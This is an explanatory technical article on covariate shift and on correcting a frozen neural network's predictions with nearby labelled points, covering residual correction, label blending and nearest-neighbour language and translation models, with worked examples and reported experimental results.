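# Correcting a frozen neural network with nearby training points under covariate shift

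## Covariate shift and why a trained network errs under it

In supervised learning, a computer fits a model to examples that each pair an input with its correct answer, the label. A hospital might fit one to past patients' records, with symptoms and test results as the inputs and the eventual diagnosis as the label. The standard guarantees for such a model assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, but often they don't. If a second hospital adopts the model and its patients are twenty years older on average, inputs that were rare in training become common. Errors on those inputs hardly affected the model's average error before, but now they make up most of it.

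One remedy leaves the trained model unchanged and corrects each prediction using the known labels of stored examples that resemble the new input. Whether this works depends on what has changed between training and use, and on why the model makes its errors.

### What can shift

Write $p_S(x,y)$ for the source distribution, from which the training examples come, and $p_T(x,y)$ for the target distribution, from which the test inputs come. Each factors into a distribution of inputs and a distribution of labels given the input, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Under covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable) only the first factor changes:

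$$p_S(x)\neq p_T(x),\qquad p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x).$$

The two hospitals fit this pattern because they have different mixes of patients, but a given set of symptoms points to the same disease at both. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar pair as its example.

In label shift, by contrast, the frequency of each label changes while the distribution of inputs given the label, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with the disease, and still in use during a January outbreak. Pneumonia causes the same symptoms in both months, but it is far more common in January, so a cough is stronger evidence of it than in August.

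Finally, the labelling rule itself can change, which textbooks call concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, whose everyday name varies by region in the United States, so the right label for the same drink depends on the region.

Whether old labels are worth retrieving depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, a stored example very close to the test input has a label from nearly the same distribution as the test label, provided that $p(y\mid x)$ varies smoothly. In the January clinic, August's labels would pull a prediction the wrong way, because too few of August's coughing patients had pneumonia. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that real shifts often combine several kinds. Unlabelled test inputs can't show which kind of shift is present. *Dive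 into Deep Learning* points out that if every cat became a "dog" overnight, the inputs would look the same as before. Covariate shift is therefore an assumption that has to be justified by knowledge of the problem.

Retrieval also requires the training set to contain relevant examples. The same chapter describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. The data therefore included no healthy older men, the people it was most important to recognise, and reusing the existing labels could not have supplied them.

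### The frozen predictor and its datastore

A frozen predictor, $f$ from here on, is a trained model whose stored weights nobody permanently changes after training. Beside it sits a datastore, a collection of labelled points. These may be the training examples themselves or others that someone gathered later. The neighbours of a test input $x$ are the $k$ points in the datastore closest to it under some chosen distance, and the oldest way to use them is to ignore $f$ altogether and average their labels:

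$$\hat y_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} y_i ,$$

where $N_k(x)$ lists the $k$ neighbours. For classes instead of numbers, the neighbours vote. This is k-nearest-neighbour prediction. It has no training phase, and a new labelled point affects predictions as soon as it enters the datastore.

Distance between raw inputs is often meaningless, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. A neural network turns its input into a succession of vectors before producing an output, and one of the later vectors, the representation, tends to place similar things near each other. Systems that retrieve neighbours therefore often measure distance between representations. However, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that a learned representation can lose information about the label, and then the covariate-shift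 condition may hold for the inputs but fail for the representation. Suppose a network gives the same vector to two kinds of input, one with label 0 and the other with label 1. The average label at that vector is the second kind's share of those inputs, so it changes when the mix shifts, even though $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same.

### Too little capacity: a worked example

A small example makes the first source of error concrete. Let the truth be $y=x^2$, without noise, and let the training inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$. The model can only be a straight line, which stands in for a network with too little capacity for its task. The least-squares slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both equal $1/12$, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the means, $1/2$ and $1/3$, which gives

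$$f(x)=x-\tfrac16 .$$

The line's residual, the label minus the prediction, is $x^2-x+\tfrac16$. The line is too high between about 0.21 and 0.79 and too low outside that range, with an error of $1/6$ at either end. On the source distribution the mean squared error is $1/180$, or about 0.0056.

Let the test inputs be uniform on $[0.9,1]$. The rule $y=x^2$ still holds, so this is pure covariate shift. The mean squared error rises to 0.0151, about 2.7 times as much. The line is too low throughout the interval, by 0.12 on average; at $x=0.95$ it gives 0.783 instead of 0.9025. More training data from the same source would not help, because $x-\tfrac16$ is already the line that an infinite sample would produce. Only a tenth of the training inputs lie above 0.9, so the line with the lowest average error has large errors there and smaller ones in the middle. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the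 Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe this same situation, in which a linear model is fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial and "must make errors somewhere". The location of those errors depends on the density of the training inputs.

The usual answer to covariate shift is importance weighting, which changes the training objective. Each training example gets the weight $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so that the weighted average loss on source data equals, in expectation, the ordinary average loss on target data. Since $w$ is unknown, practitioners estimate it. In the recipe from Dive into Deep Learning, they pool the training inputs with an equal number of unlabelled test inputs, fit a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart, use its odds as the weights, and retrain the model on the weighted examples. This requires a sample of the target in advance and a full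 retraining for each new target. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) notes that performance can fall badly when a few training points get very large weights. Jiao and colleagues add that with high-dimensional inputs, the ratio has to describe changes in every coordinate, including those with no bearing on the label. The best strength of weighting is also unknown, and according to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), it depends on the noise level and on how badly the model class fits the truth, among other things.

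In the running example, the weights are 10 on $[0.9,1]$ and zero everywhere else. The weighted fit is the line $1.9x-0.902$. Its error is below one millionth on the target but 0.154 on the source, about 28 times the original line's error there, so anyone serving both kinds of input would need two models.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that in large samples the density ratio is the best choice of weight if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth. If the model is correctly specified, it is best not to weight at all, because the true function minimises the error at every $x$ and therefore the average error under any distribution of inputs. Had the model above included an $x^2$ term, the unweighted fit would have returned $x^2$ and the shift would have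 done no harm. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result for correctly specified models to finite samples. Under their conditions, once the sample is large enough, no method improves on the unweighted fit's worst case by more than a constant factor.

It is less clear how much of this applies to large neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that such networks are expressive enough to count as approximately well specified. Byrd and Lipton offer some support for this from networks they trained to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights moved the decision boundary early in training, but their effect had mostly disappeared after enough passes through the data, because a network that classifies every training example correctly has no errors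 to trade off between the classes. This evidence on covariate shift is indirect, since the weights depended on the class and not on the input, and a common penalty on large network parameters restored some of the effect. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, point out that very flexible models can also be misspecified, for instance when the true function has jumps and the model class contains only smooth functions. They proved that in such cases the unweighted fit of kernel ridge regression, a flexible method, converges to the best approximation under the *training* inputs, just as the straight line does. The straight line exaggerates the problem for a modern network, but the same mechanism operates wherever the true function is rougher than the model can fit.

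### Too few training points

The second source of error remains even when the model is flexible enough. Suppose that the truth had been a straight line after all and that the labels carried noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A line fitted to $n$ training points, uniform on $[0,1]$, then misses the true line at $x$ by an expected squared amount of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+12\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2\right).$$

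This averages $2\sigma^2/n$ over the source and $3.4\sigma^2/n$ over $[0.9,1]$. The shift still increases the error, but the increase goes to zero as $n$ grows, whereas the 0.0151 of the misspecified line does not. The increase is relatively small for a straight line because points at 0.3 help to fix its height at 0.95. Distant points help a flexible model less. Its estimate in a region depends mostly on the training points there, and if there are $m$ of them, the variance of the estimate shrinks like $\sigma^2/m$ however large the rest of the training set is.

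Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, studied both effects when an example's probability of entering the training set depends on its input. Zadrozny calls a learner *local* if its output in the limit of infinite data depends only on $p(y\mid x)$, and *global* if its output also depends on $p(x)$. Covariate shift does not harm a local learner in this limit, as long as every input has some chance of selection. With finite data, the learner's estimates are noisier where selection is unlikely.

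To test this division, Zadrozny trained four methods on a standard dataset in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to enter the training set as people over 30, then tested them on an unbiased sample. For logistic regression, a local learner, the gap between biased and unbiased training narrowed as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, a global learner, got worse with more biased data, and for a soft-margin support vector machine, also global, the gap did not close. Contrary to the theory, which had classed decision trees as global learners, they did very well.

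The argument for counting logistic regression as local needs Shimodaira's proviso that the model is correctly specified. If the true log-odds are curved, the fitted coefficients depend on where the inputs lie, just as the slope of the straight line does. Nearest-neighbour prediction doesn't require the true function to have a particular overall shape. If $k$ grows with the datastore but more slowly, the neighbours get closer to $x$ and the average of their labels approaches the true average at $x$, whatever the density elsewhere. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a proof by Kpotufe and Martinet that, when the true function is suitably smooth, an unweighted nearest-neighbour classifier attains the best possible rate of learning under covariate shift. Pairing a frozen network with its neighbours is attractive because the neighbours' labels aren't affected by the compromises of the global fit.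 The correction is still limited by scarce data, because there are few neighbours in regions that the training set covers poorly.

### One correction for each input

From here on, a local correction is any change that a system makes to one prediction using the neighbours of that test input. ("Local" does not imply a connection with Zadrozny's local learners.) Each test input gets its own correction, and $f$ does not change. The method needs no batch of test inputs and no estimate of $p_T(x)$. It can correct a single query at 0.95 because stored points on either side have labels near 0.90, which is evidence that the prediction of 0.783 is too low.

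Many methods for adapting models at test time use only unlabelled test inputs. In self-supervised test-time training, as Niu and colleagues describe it, the network also learns an auxiliary task that needs no human labels, such as recognising which way up a picture is, and at test time it takes gradient steps on that task before it predicts. Tent adjusts the network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions, $-\sum_c \hat y_c\log\hat y_c$, which makes them more confident. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) only subtracts the mean representation of the test inputs so far. After one batch of 64 images, this raised an image classifier's accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs from 55.6% to 59.2%. Such methods can therefore work with little data, but they depend on a stand-in for the real loss. The guarantees in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*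 (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assume that the gradient of the stand-in loss roughly agrees with that of the true loss, and minimising entropy can also reinforce a confident mistake. In the running example, no number of unlabelled inputs between 0.9 and 1 would show that the line runs too low there.

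## The local correction and when it lowers error

A few labelled points between 0.9 and 1 are enough to show that the line runs too low there. Local corrections use such points in three ways. Label blending averages the network's output with the neighbours' labels. Residual correction adds a weighted average of the neighbours' residuals to the output. Neighbour fine-tuning trains a copy of the network on the neighbours and discards the copy after one prediction. Residual correction is the easiest to analyse, and its error formula also explains a good deal about label blending and fine-tuning.

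### The error of a corrected prediction

Suppose that each label is a true average plus noise, $y_i=\mu(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where $\mu(x)$ is the mean label at $x$ and the noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Under covariate shift, $\mu$ is the same function for source and target. The true residual $r(x)=\mu(x)-f(x)$ is the amount that the frozen predictor is missing at $x$. Nobody can observe it directly, but at a stored point the observed residual is a noisy measurement of it, because $y_i-f(x_i)=r(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$. Residual correction predicts

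$$\hat y(x)=f(x)+\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} w_i\,\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

The weights may all equal $1/k$ or favour closer points. *ResMem* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this estimator for image classifiers and language models, with weights that fall exponentially with the distance between representations. For classification, the label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, $f(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and the formula applies to each entry.

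Subtracting $\mu(x)$ from both sides gives the error:

$$\hat y(x)-\mu(x)=\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,r(x_i)-r(x)\Bigr)+\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i .$$

Now square this and average over the noise, keeping $f$ and the positions of the neighbours fixed. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. With $\bar r=\sum_i w_i\,r(x_i)$ for the average true residual over the neighbours,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat y(x)-\mu(x))^2\bigr]=\bigl(r(x)-\bar r\bigr)^2+\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

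With equal weights, the last term is $\sigma^2/k$. Unequal weights act like fewer neighbours. For example, three points with weights ½, ¼ and ¼ leave as much noise as 2.7 equally weighted points. The noise in a fresh label at $x$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the error with or without a correction, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

If $f$ is zero everywhere, the residuals are the labels and the estimator is ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction. Carnegie Mellon University's *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), a set of lecture notes, splits the error of that method in the same way, into an approximation error and averaged noise of variance $\sigma^2/k$. A larger $k$ reduces the noise but brings in more distant points. Including $f$ makes the approximation error depend on how much the *residual* varies among the neighbours. If a network's predictions are too low by about the same amount throughout a region,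 the error there is easy to correct, however much the labels vary.

Yang and colleagues proved a version of this for noiseless data and a single neighbour. The true function is linear with a coefficient vector of length 1, but the model's coefficient vector is limited to length at most $L<1$, so the model cannot fit it. As the training data grows, the model's mean squared error levels off at $(1-L)^2$. Adding the nearest training point's residual to the model's prediction brings the error to zero as the datastore grows (though slowly in high dimensions), because the nearest point converges to the test input and its residual converges to $r(x)$.

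### The break-even condition

Without a correction, the squared error at $x$ is $r(x)^2$. So, with equal weights, the correction lowers the expected error exactly when

$$\bigl(r(x)-\bar r\bigr)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}<r(x)^2,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{k}<\bar r\,\bigl(2r(x)-\bar r\bigr).$$

The right-hand side of the second form is positive only if $\bar r$ has the same sign as $r(x)$ and is less than twice as large. The neighbours therefore don't have to match the test input very well. An average residual that is half or one and a half times the correct size still removes three quarters of the squared error, not counting noise. But if the network is too low at $x$ and too high at the neighbours, the correction increases the error even when the labels have no noise.

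To see the noise at work, add label noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the running example, so that $\sigma^2=0.04$. An infinite sample still produces the line $f(x)=x-\tfrac16$. At $x=0.95$ the output is 0.783, the truth is 0.9025 and the true residual is 0.119, so the uncorrected squared error is 0.0142. Neighbours spread over $[0.9,1]$ have an average true residual of 0.12, which is almost exactly right. The mismatch contributes less than one millionth, and nearly all of the remaining error is noise:

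- ten neighbours reduce the expected squared error to 0.004;
- three reduce it only to 0.0133;
- two raise it to 0.02.

Near $x=0.211$, where the line crosses the curve, the output is already correct. Correcting it with ten neighbours raises the squared error there from zero to 0.004, and no choice of $k$ can improve on the uncorrected output.

The same comparison shows why covariate shift can favour the correction. Suppose a datastore has 100 points spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and every prediction is corrected with the ten nearest. On source inputs, the mean squared error falls from 0.0056 to about 0.0041, although the correction increases the error for just under half of those inputs. On target inputs between 0.9 and 1, the mean squared error falls from 0.0151 to about 0.0043. The correction adds the same noise in both cases, but it removes more error on the target inputs because the line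 fits poorly there. A shift towards 0.211 would instead make the correction less useful.

In experiments with real networks, the correction also helps more when the network is less accurate. Yang and colleagues stopped training a small image classifier at different points. After 128 passes through the data, its accuracy was 34.0%, and the correction added 15.3 percentage points. After 256 passes, its accuracy was 56.6%, and the correction added 2.9 points. Some predictions get worse even when the average improves. In the main image experiment, the correction changed 5.89% of the test predictions from wrong to right and 2.70% from right to wrong. For a small language model predicting the next word, the shares were 5.37% and 2.44%. In both tasks, about a third of the changes that affected correctness were harmful.

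### How strongly to correct

Applying the full correction or none at all is often not the best choice. Suppose that we multiply the neighbours' average residual by a strength $\alpha$ before adding it. The expected squared error becomes $(r(x)-\alpha\bar r)^2+\alpha^2\sigma^2/k$, which is smallest at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{r(x)\,\bar r}{\bar r^2+\sigma^2/k}.$$

Any strength between 0 and $2\alpha^*$ lowers the error, provided that $\alpha^*$ is positive. The full correction, $\alpha=1$, therefore lowers the error exactly when $\alpha^*$ is above one half, which is another form of the break-even condition. With two neighbours at $x=0.95$, the best strength is 0.42 and gives an expected error of 0.0083, compared with 0.02 for the full correction. Two noisy neighbours can therefore help if the correction is applied at less than full strength. With ten neighbours, the best strength is 0.78 and gives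 an error of 0.0031, compared with 0.004 for the full correction.

The difficulty is that $\alpha^*$ depends on $r(x)$, the very quantity that nobody knows. One way round this is to estimate a common strength from stored points, whose labels are available. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Operators*, did so for a frozen network that receives a few solved examples of a mathematical problem as part of its input and then solves a new one. They withheld each example in turn, had the network predict its answer from the others, and recorded the held-out residual $R_h$. They then formed a weighted average $\Delta_h$ of the residuals at the other examples, as if example $h$ were the test input. Leaving aside a safeguard against division by zero, the fitted strength is

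$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_h \Delta_h R_h}{\sum_h \Delta_h^2},$$

cut off below at 0 and above at 1. On average, $\Delta_hR_h$ estimates the numerator of $\alpha^*$ and $\Delta_h^2$ its denominator, noise included. If the residuals at the other examples do not predict the withheld ones, $\hat\alpha$ falls towards zero and the network's output stays as it was. The rule also applies a correction only if it lowers the squared error on the withheld examples.

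In tests on problems about steering a crowd at the lowest cost, with five examples per problem, the correction alone lowered the network's mean error by 1.8–4.6% on one family of problems and by 40–45% on another. The correction's strength is set from all five examples together, so it can't be adjusted separately for a test input where the network is already right and a nearby one where it isn't.

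*RACE* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made that decision separately for each input. It used four frozen forecasting models, which predict how a series of measurements continues, and retrieved 60 similar stretches of past data for each forecast. On blood-glucose readings, adding the plain average of the neighbours' residuals lowered the mean squared error by 22.3% and the mean absolute error by 9.9%. On web and cloud-computing workloads, the same procedure lowered the squared error by 1.8% but raised the absolute error by 5.8%. The correction may have reduced some very large errors, which can dominate the squared error in data with sudden bursts, while making many ordinary forecasts slightly worse.

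Their remedy was a small classifier trained on past forecasts to predict whether the correction would lower the squared error. Its inputs include how well the neighbours' residuals agree and how large the proposed correction is. In effect, it learns the break-even condition. Adding it to the plain average turned the 5.8% loss on workloads into a 1.0% gain, while the glucose results barely changed. The classifier still lets some harmful corrections through. In one workload example, the frozen forecast already followed the general level of the series, and the remaining variation in the future values was rapid fluctuation. The retrieved histories looked similar to the query, but correcting the forecast made it worse. As at $x=0.211$, there was little error to remove, and the correction mostly added noise.

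### Neighbours on one side

At $x=0.95$ the neighbours lie on both sides of the test input. Covariate shift often moves test inputs towards the edge of the source data, where most of the stored points lie on one side of the input, towards the bulk of the data. Averaging residuals differs most from averaging labels near this edge.

The neighbours spread over $[0.9,1]$ in the earlier example have an average label of 0.903 and an average residual of 0.12, ignoring noise. The table gives the distance between each prediction and the truth.

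| Test input | True value | No correction | Average of labels | Residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 0.047 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.277 | 0.307 | 0.157 |

In the middle of the interval, the two methods agree. At the edge, label averaging has twice the error of residual correction. At 1.1, outside the data, label averaging has a larger error than the uncorrected line, while residual correction still reduces the line's error by more than 40%.

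The slopes explain the difference. If $\bar x$ is the average position of the neighbours, label averaging misses by about $\mu'(x)(x-\bar x)$, since it ignores how much the true function $\mu$ changes between $\bar x$ and $x$. Residual correction misses by about $(\mu'(x)-f'(x))(x-\bar x)$. At $x=1$, $\mu$ has a slope of 2 and the network $f$ has a slope of 1, so the network already captures half of this change. In general, residual correction has the smaller bias when $f$ slopes in the same direction as $\mu$ and less than twice as steeply. If $f$ slopes the wrong way near $x$, label averaging would be better.

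Statisticians have used the same idea with random forests, which predict by averaging the training labels in the region where an input falls. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes a procedure that fits a linear model, fits a forest to its residuals, and adds the two. The sum typically does better than a forest alone if the truth is the sum of a linear and a nonlinear part, as $x^2$ is here. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, combined forests with penalised regression and found that the combination can give reliable predictions outside the range of the training data. That depends on the regression capturing the trend correctly. In the running example, the improvement at 1.1 relies on the residual continuing to grow beyond $x=1$, and no stored point can show whether it does.

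Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*, used real data to compare fitting a Gaussian process to a trained network's residuals with fitting one directly to the labels. A Gaussian process predicts from stored values, giving more weight to similar points. Adding the predicted residuals to the network's output lowered the error on all 12 of their regression datasets, while the process fitted to labels did significantly worse than the network on seven of them. In a separate test on estimating people's ages from photographs, the average error was 7.43 years for the network, 6.35 for the corrected network and 36.45 for the process fitted to labels. On red wine ratings, however, fitting the labels directly gave the lowest error of the three. Qiu and colleagues explain the general pattern by saying that the residuals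 are simpler than the labels if the network has captured structure the Gaussian process would miss, but may not be if the network has added spurious structure of its own. The residual version also used the network's output to judge similarity, so not all of the difference comes from the residuals. These experiments did not involve a deliberate covariate shift.

### Memorised training points

The error formula treats the noise in the neighbours' labels as independent of $f$. This fails if the datastore consists of the examples that trained the network, because training pulls $f(x_i)$ towards $y_i$, noise included. In the extreme case the network fits every training label exactly. All the residuals in the datastore are then zero, and the corrected prediction equals the uncorrected one:

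$$f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat y(x)=f(x)+\sum_i w_i\cdot 0=f(x).$$

The network may still be badly wrong between the training points, but its training residuals no longer contain evidence of those errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and intended ResMem for cases where the network is too small, or the dataset too large, for exact fitting. Qiu and colleagues likewise note that their method can't help a network with zero training loss if the method learns the residuals from the same data.

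Partial memorisation causes a milder version of the problem. For least-squares regression there is an exact formula. Let $f^{(-i)}$ be the model fitted without example $i$. Then

$$y_i-f(x_i)=(1-h_i)\,\bigl(y_i-f^{(-i)}(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $h_i$, the leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the fit at $x_i$ moves when $y_i$ changes. The training residual is the held-out residual shrunk by the factor $1-h_i$. For a straight line fitted to 100 points spread evenly over $[0,1]$, the leverage is at most about 0.04, so the running example loses very little. A model flexible enough to pass through every point has a leverage of 1 and loses everything. Deep networks don't obey this formula exactly, but they run the same risk, and a system that corrected its predictions with such shrunken residuals would correct too little without any outward sign of trouble.

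The simplest solution is to compute residuals only at held-out points, which the network never trained on. These can be examples set aside before training or labels collected afterwards. New labels are ideal, especially from the target region. Setting old ones aside leaves fewer examples for either the network or the datastore. If only half of the 100 points in the running example are available as neighbours, the ten nearest to $x=1$ stretch back to 0.8, their average residual drops to 0.08, and the corrected prediction's error rises from 0.047 to 0.087. *Chain of Operators* avoids this trade-off because its network takes the examples as part of its input, so leaving one out requires another prediction but no retraining.

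For an ordinary network, cross-fitting makes every training example usable. It takes three steps:

1. Split the training set into $K$ parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, train a model on the other $K-1$ folds and compute its residuals on the fold left out.
3. Pool the residuals into one datastore.

Cross-fitting gives every example a residual from a model that never saw its label. It is standard in causal inference, where researchers often estimate an average quantity, such as the effect of a treatment, by adding a residual-based correction to a fitted model's estimate. In a simulation in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), using the same data to fit the model and compute the correction shifts the estimates markedly away from the truth, and splitting the sample removes the bias. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial*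 (2026) explains that training residuals may be too small to provide the intended correction, which also applies here. Five or ten folds are common, according to *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023). *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) notes that researchers who cross-fit already have the held-out errors.

Using five folds means five more training runs, which take considerable compute for a large network. The pooled residuals also come from the fold models, while the correction is applied to $f$, which was trained on all the data. Causal inference doesn't have this mismatch in the same form. The mismatch hardly matters if the error comes from too little capacity. For example, five lines fitted to different four-fifths of the data all run too low near $x=1$, by nearly the same amount. If the error comes from scarce data or random initialization,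 the fold models may make different mistakes from $f$, and larger ones where the missing fold held most of the nearby examples. Adding their residuals to $f$ could then overshoot. One can instead correct the average of the fold models, but this requires storing and running all of them.

Under squared loss, fine-tuning a temporary copy of the network on the neighbours doesn't by itself help if their residuals are zero. Each training step changes the output at $x$ by a sum of those residuals, with coefficients that depend on the network's gradients, so zero residuals leave the copy unchanged.

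The remaining option is to use the neighbours' labels, which memorisation leaves unchanged. If the network fits these labels exactly, their average equals the average of its outputs at the neighbours, and blending that average with $f(x)$ smooths out some of the memorised noise. This requires no held-out data or further training, but it brings back the bias of label averaging when the neighbours lie on one side of $x$.

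## Blending the network's output with the neighbours' labels

With a blending weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, label blending predicts

$$\hat y(x)=(1-\lambda)\,f(x)+\lambda\,\bar y,\qquad \bar y=\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}w_i\,y_i .$$

At $\lambda=0$ the system returns the frozen predictor's output, and at $\lambda=1$ it does ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction. In classification, $f(x)$ and $\bar y$ are both lists of probabilities that sum to 1, so the blend is as well. (Residual correction can push a probability below zero.)

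The error formula for a residual correction of strength $\alpha$ carries over with one substitution. Write $\bar\mu$ for the neighbours' average label without noise. If the noise in their labels is independent of $f$, and the neighbours count equally, the expected squared error is

$$\bigl(r(x)-\lambda(\bar\mu-f(x))\bigr)^2+\lambda^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Blending can therefore help only if the neighbours' average label lies on the same side of the network's output as the truth. In the running example, this holds at $x=0.95$, where the best weight with ten neighbours is 0.78, the same as for residual correction. At $x=1.1$, beyond the data, the truth is 1.21, which is above the network's output of 0.933, but the neighbours' average of 0.903 is below it, so every positive weight makes the prediction worse.

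### The nearest-neighbour language model

Much of the evidence on label blending comes from language models. A language model reads the text so far, called the context, and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The next token acts as the label, so any text supplies labelled points without human annotators. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used this to build the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, around a frozen network. It works in four steps:

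1. Run the network once over a collection of text. At each position, store a key, which is the network's representation of the context, and a value, which is the token that came next.
2. At test time, compute the representation of the new context and find the $k$ closest keys. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024.
3. Turn the squared distances $d_i$ into weights, and give each token the total weight of the neighbours that have it as their value:

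$$w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}},\qquad p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}w_i .$$

4. Mix the result with the network's own distribution:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x).$$

Suppose a network trained on general news is given the text "The trawler returned to the port of", and the datastore contains Norwegian shipping reports. The system retrieves four neighbours at squared distances 1, 2, 2 and 3, whose next words are Bergen, Bergen, Hamburg and Oslo. Their unscaled weights are 0.368, 0.135, 0.135 and 0.050, which sum to 0.688. The probability of Bergen based on the neighbours is therefore $(0.368+0.135)/0.688=0.73$.

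| Next word | Network | Neighbours | Blend, λ = 0.25 | Blend, λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Hamburg | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Bergen | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Oslo | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.23 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

With the smaller weight, Rotterdam remains the most likely word, but Bergen's probability has more than quadrupled. With the larger weight, Bergen comes first.

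Researchers usually score language models by the log loss, $-\ln p$ of the token that actually came next, or by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a uniform guess among 20 tokens, and lower is better. Blending raises the probability of the correct token exactly when the neighbours give it a higher probability than the network does. Otherwise blending can lower that probability, but never below $(1-\lambda)$ times the network's value. At $\lambda=0.25$, the log loss of a token can therefore rise by at most 0.29. There is no such limit on how far it can fall, so a few large improvements can outweigh many small losses.

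The neighbours' labels could not replace the network's output. They give zero probability to any word that is not among them, and one such word in a test text makes the perplexity infinite. According to *Memory Decoder* (2025), the neighbours' distribution typically covers only two or three of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

### Datastores from the same domain and from a new one

Khandelwal and colleagues first used the network's own training text as the datastore. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia, this lowered the perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. They also gave a datastore of 3 billion tokens to a network trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Its perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73, below the 15.17 of a network trained on all 3 billion.

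"Generalization through Memorization" also tested a change of domain. A Wikipedia-trained network had a perplexity of 34.84 on novels and other books, and adding a datastore of other books lowered this to 20.47. A network trained on books reached 11.89, so retrieval closed more than half of the gap. The best blending weight rose from 0.25 on Wikipedia to 0.65 on books. This fits the error formula, which gives the neighbours more weight when the network's error is larger.

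The translation version, kNN-MT, gives a clearer comparison of old and new labels. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020) starts from a German–English system trained mainly on news. Each key represents the German sentence and the English translation so far, and each value is the next English token. The method also divides the distances by a temperature before computing the weights. In the trawler example, a temperature of 10 would lower Bergen's share from 0.73 to 0.52, close to the half it would get in a simple vote.

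They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Over five new domains (medicine, law, information technology, the Koran and film subtitles), the network alone averaged 33.82. A datastore from each domain raised this to 42.63, and a single datastore covering all the domains raised it to 43.04. The best average earlier researchers had reported for systems trained on these domains was 41.26. A datastore containing only the original news training data raised the network's average by about one point, to 34.89. On medical text, the news data raised the score from 39.91 to 40.22, while medical data raised it to 54.35.

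So nearly all of the gain required labelled text from the new domain. These experiments also go beyond pure covariate shift, because the correct output for the same input can change between domains. A lawyer and a journalist may translate the same German phrase differently, and a novel may continue a sentence differently from an encyclopaedia. A datastore from the new domain supplies both examples in the right region and labels that follow the new domain's usage, and the scores don't separate the two benefits. The keys still come from a network trained on the old domain. *Bridging the Domain Gaps in Context Representations* (2023) reports that this mismatch makes retrieval less effective, and proposes revising the keys before use.

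Retrieving neighbours can be slow and take a lot of storage. With billions of stored tokens, kNN-MT translated about a hundred times more slowly than the network alone. *MLP Memory* (2025) puts the WikiText-103 datastore at nearly 500 gigabytes even for a small network. It trains a compact module to imitate the retrieved distributions instead of searching a datastore.

### Where the gain comes from

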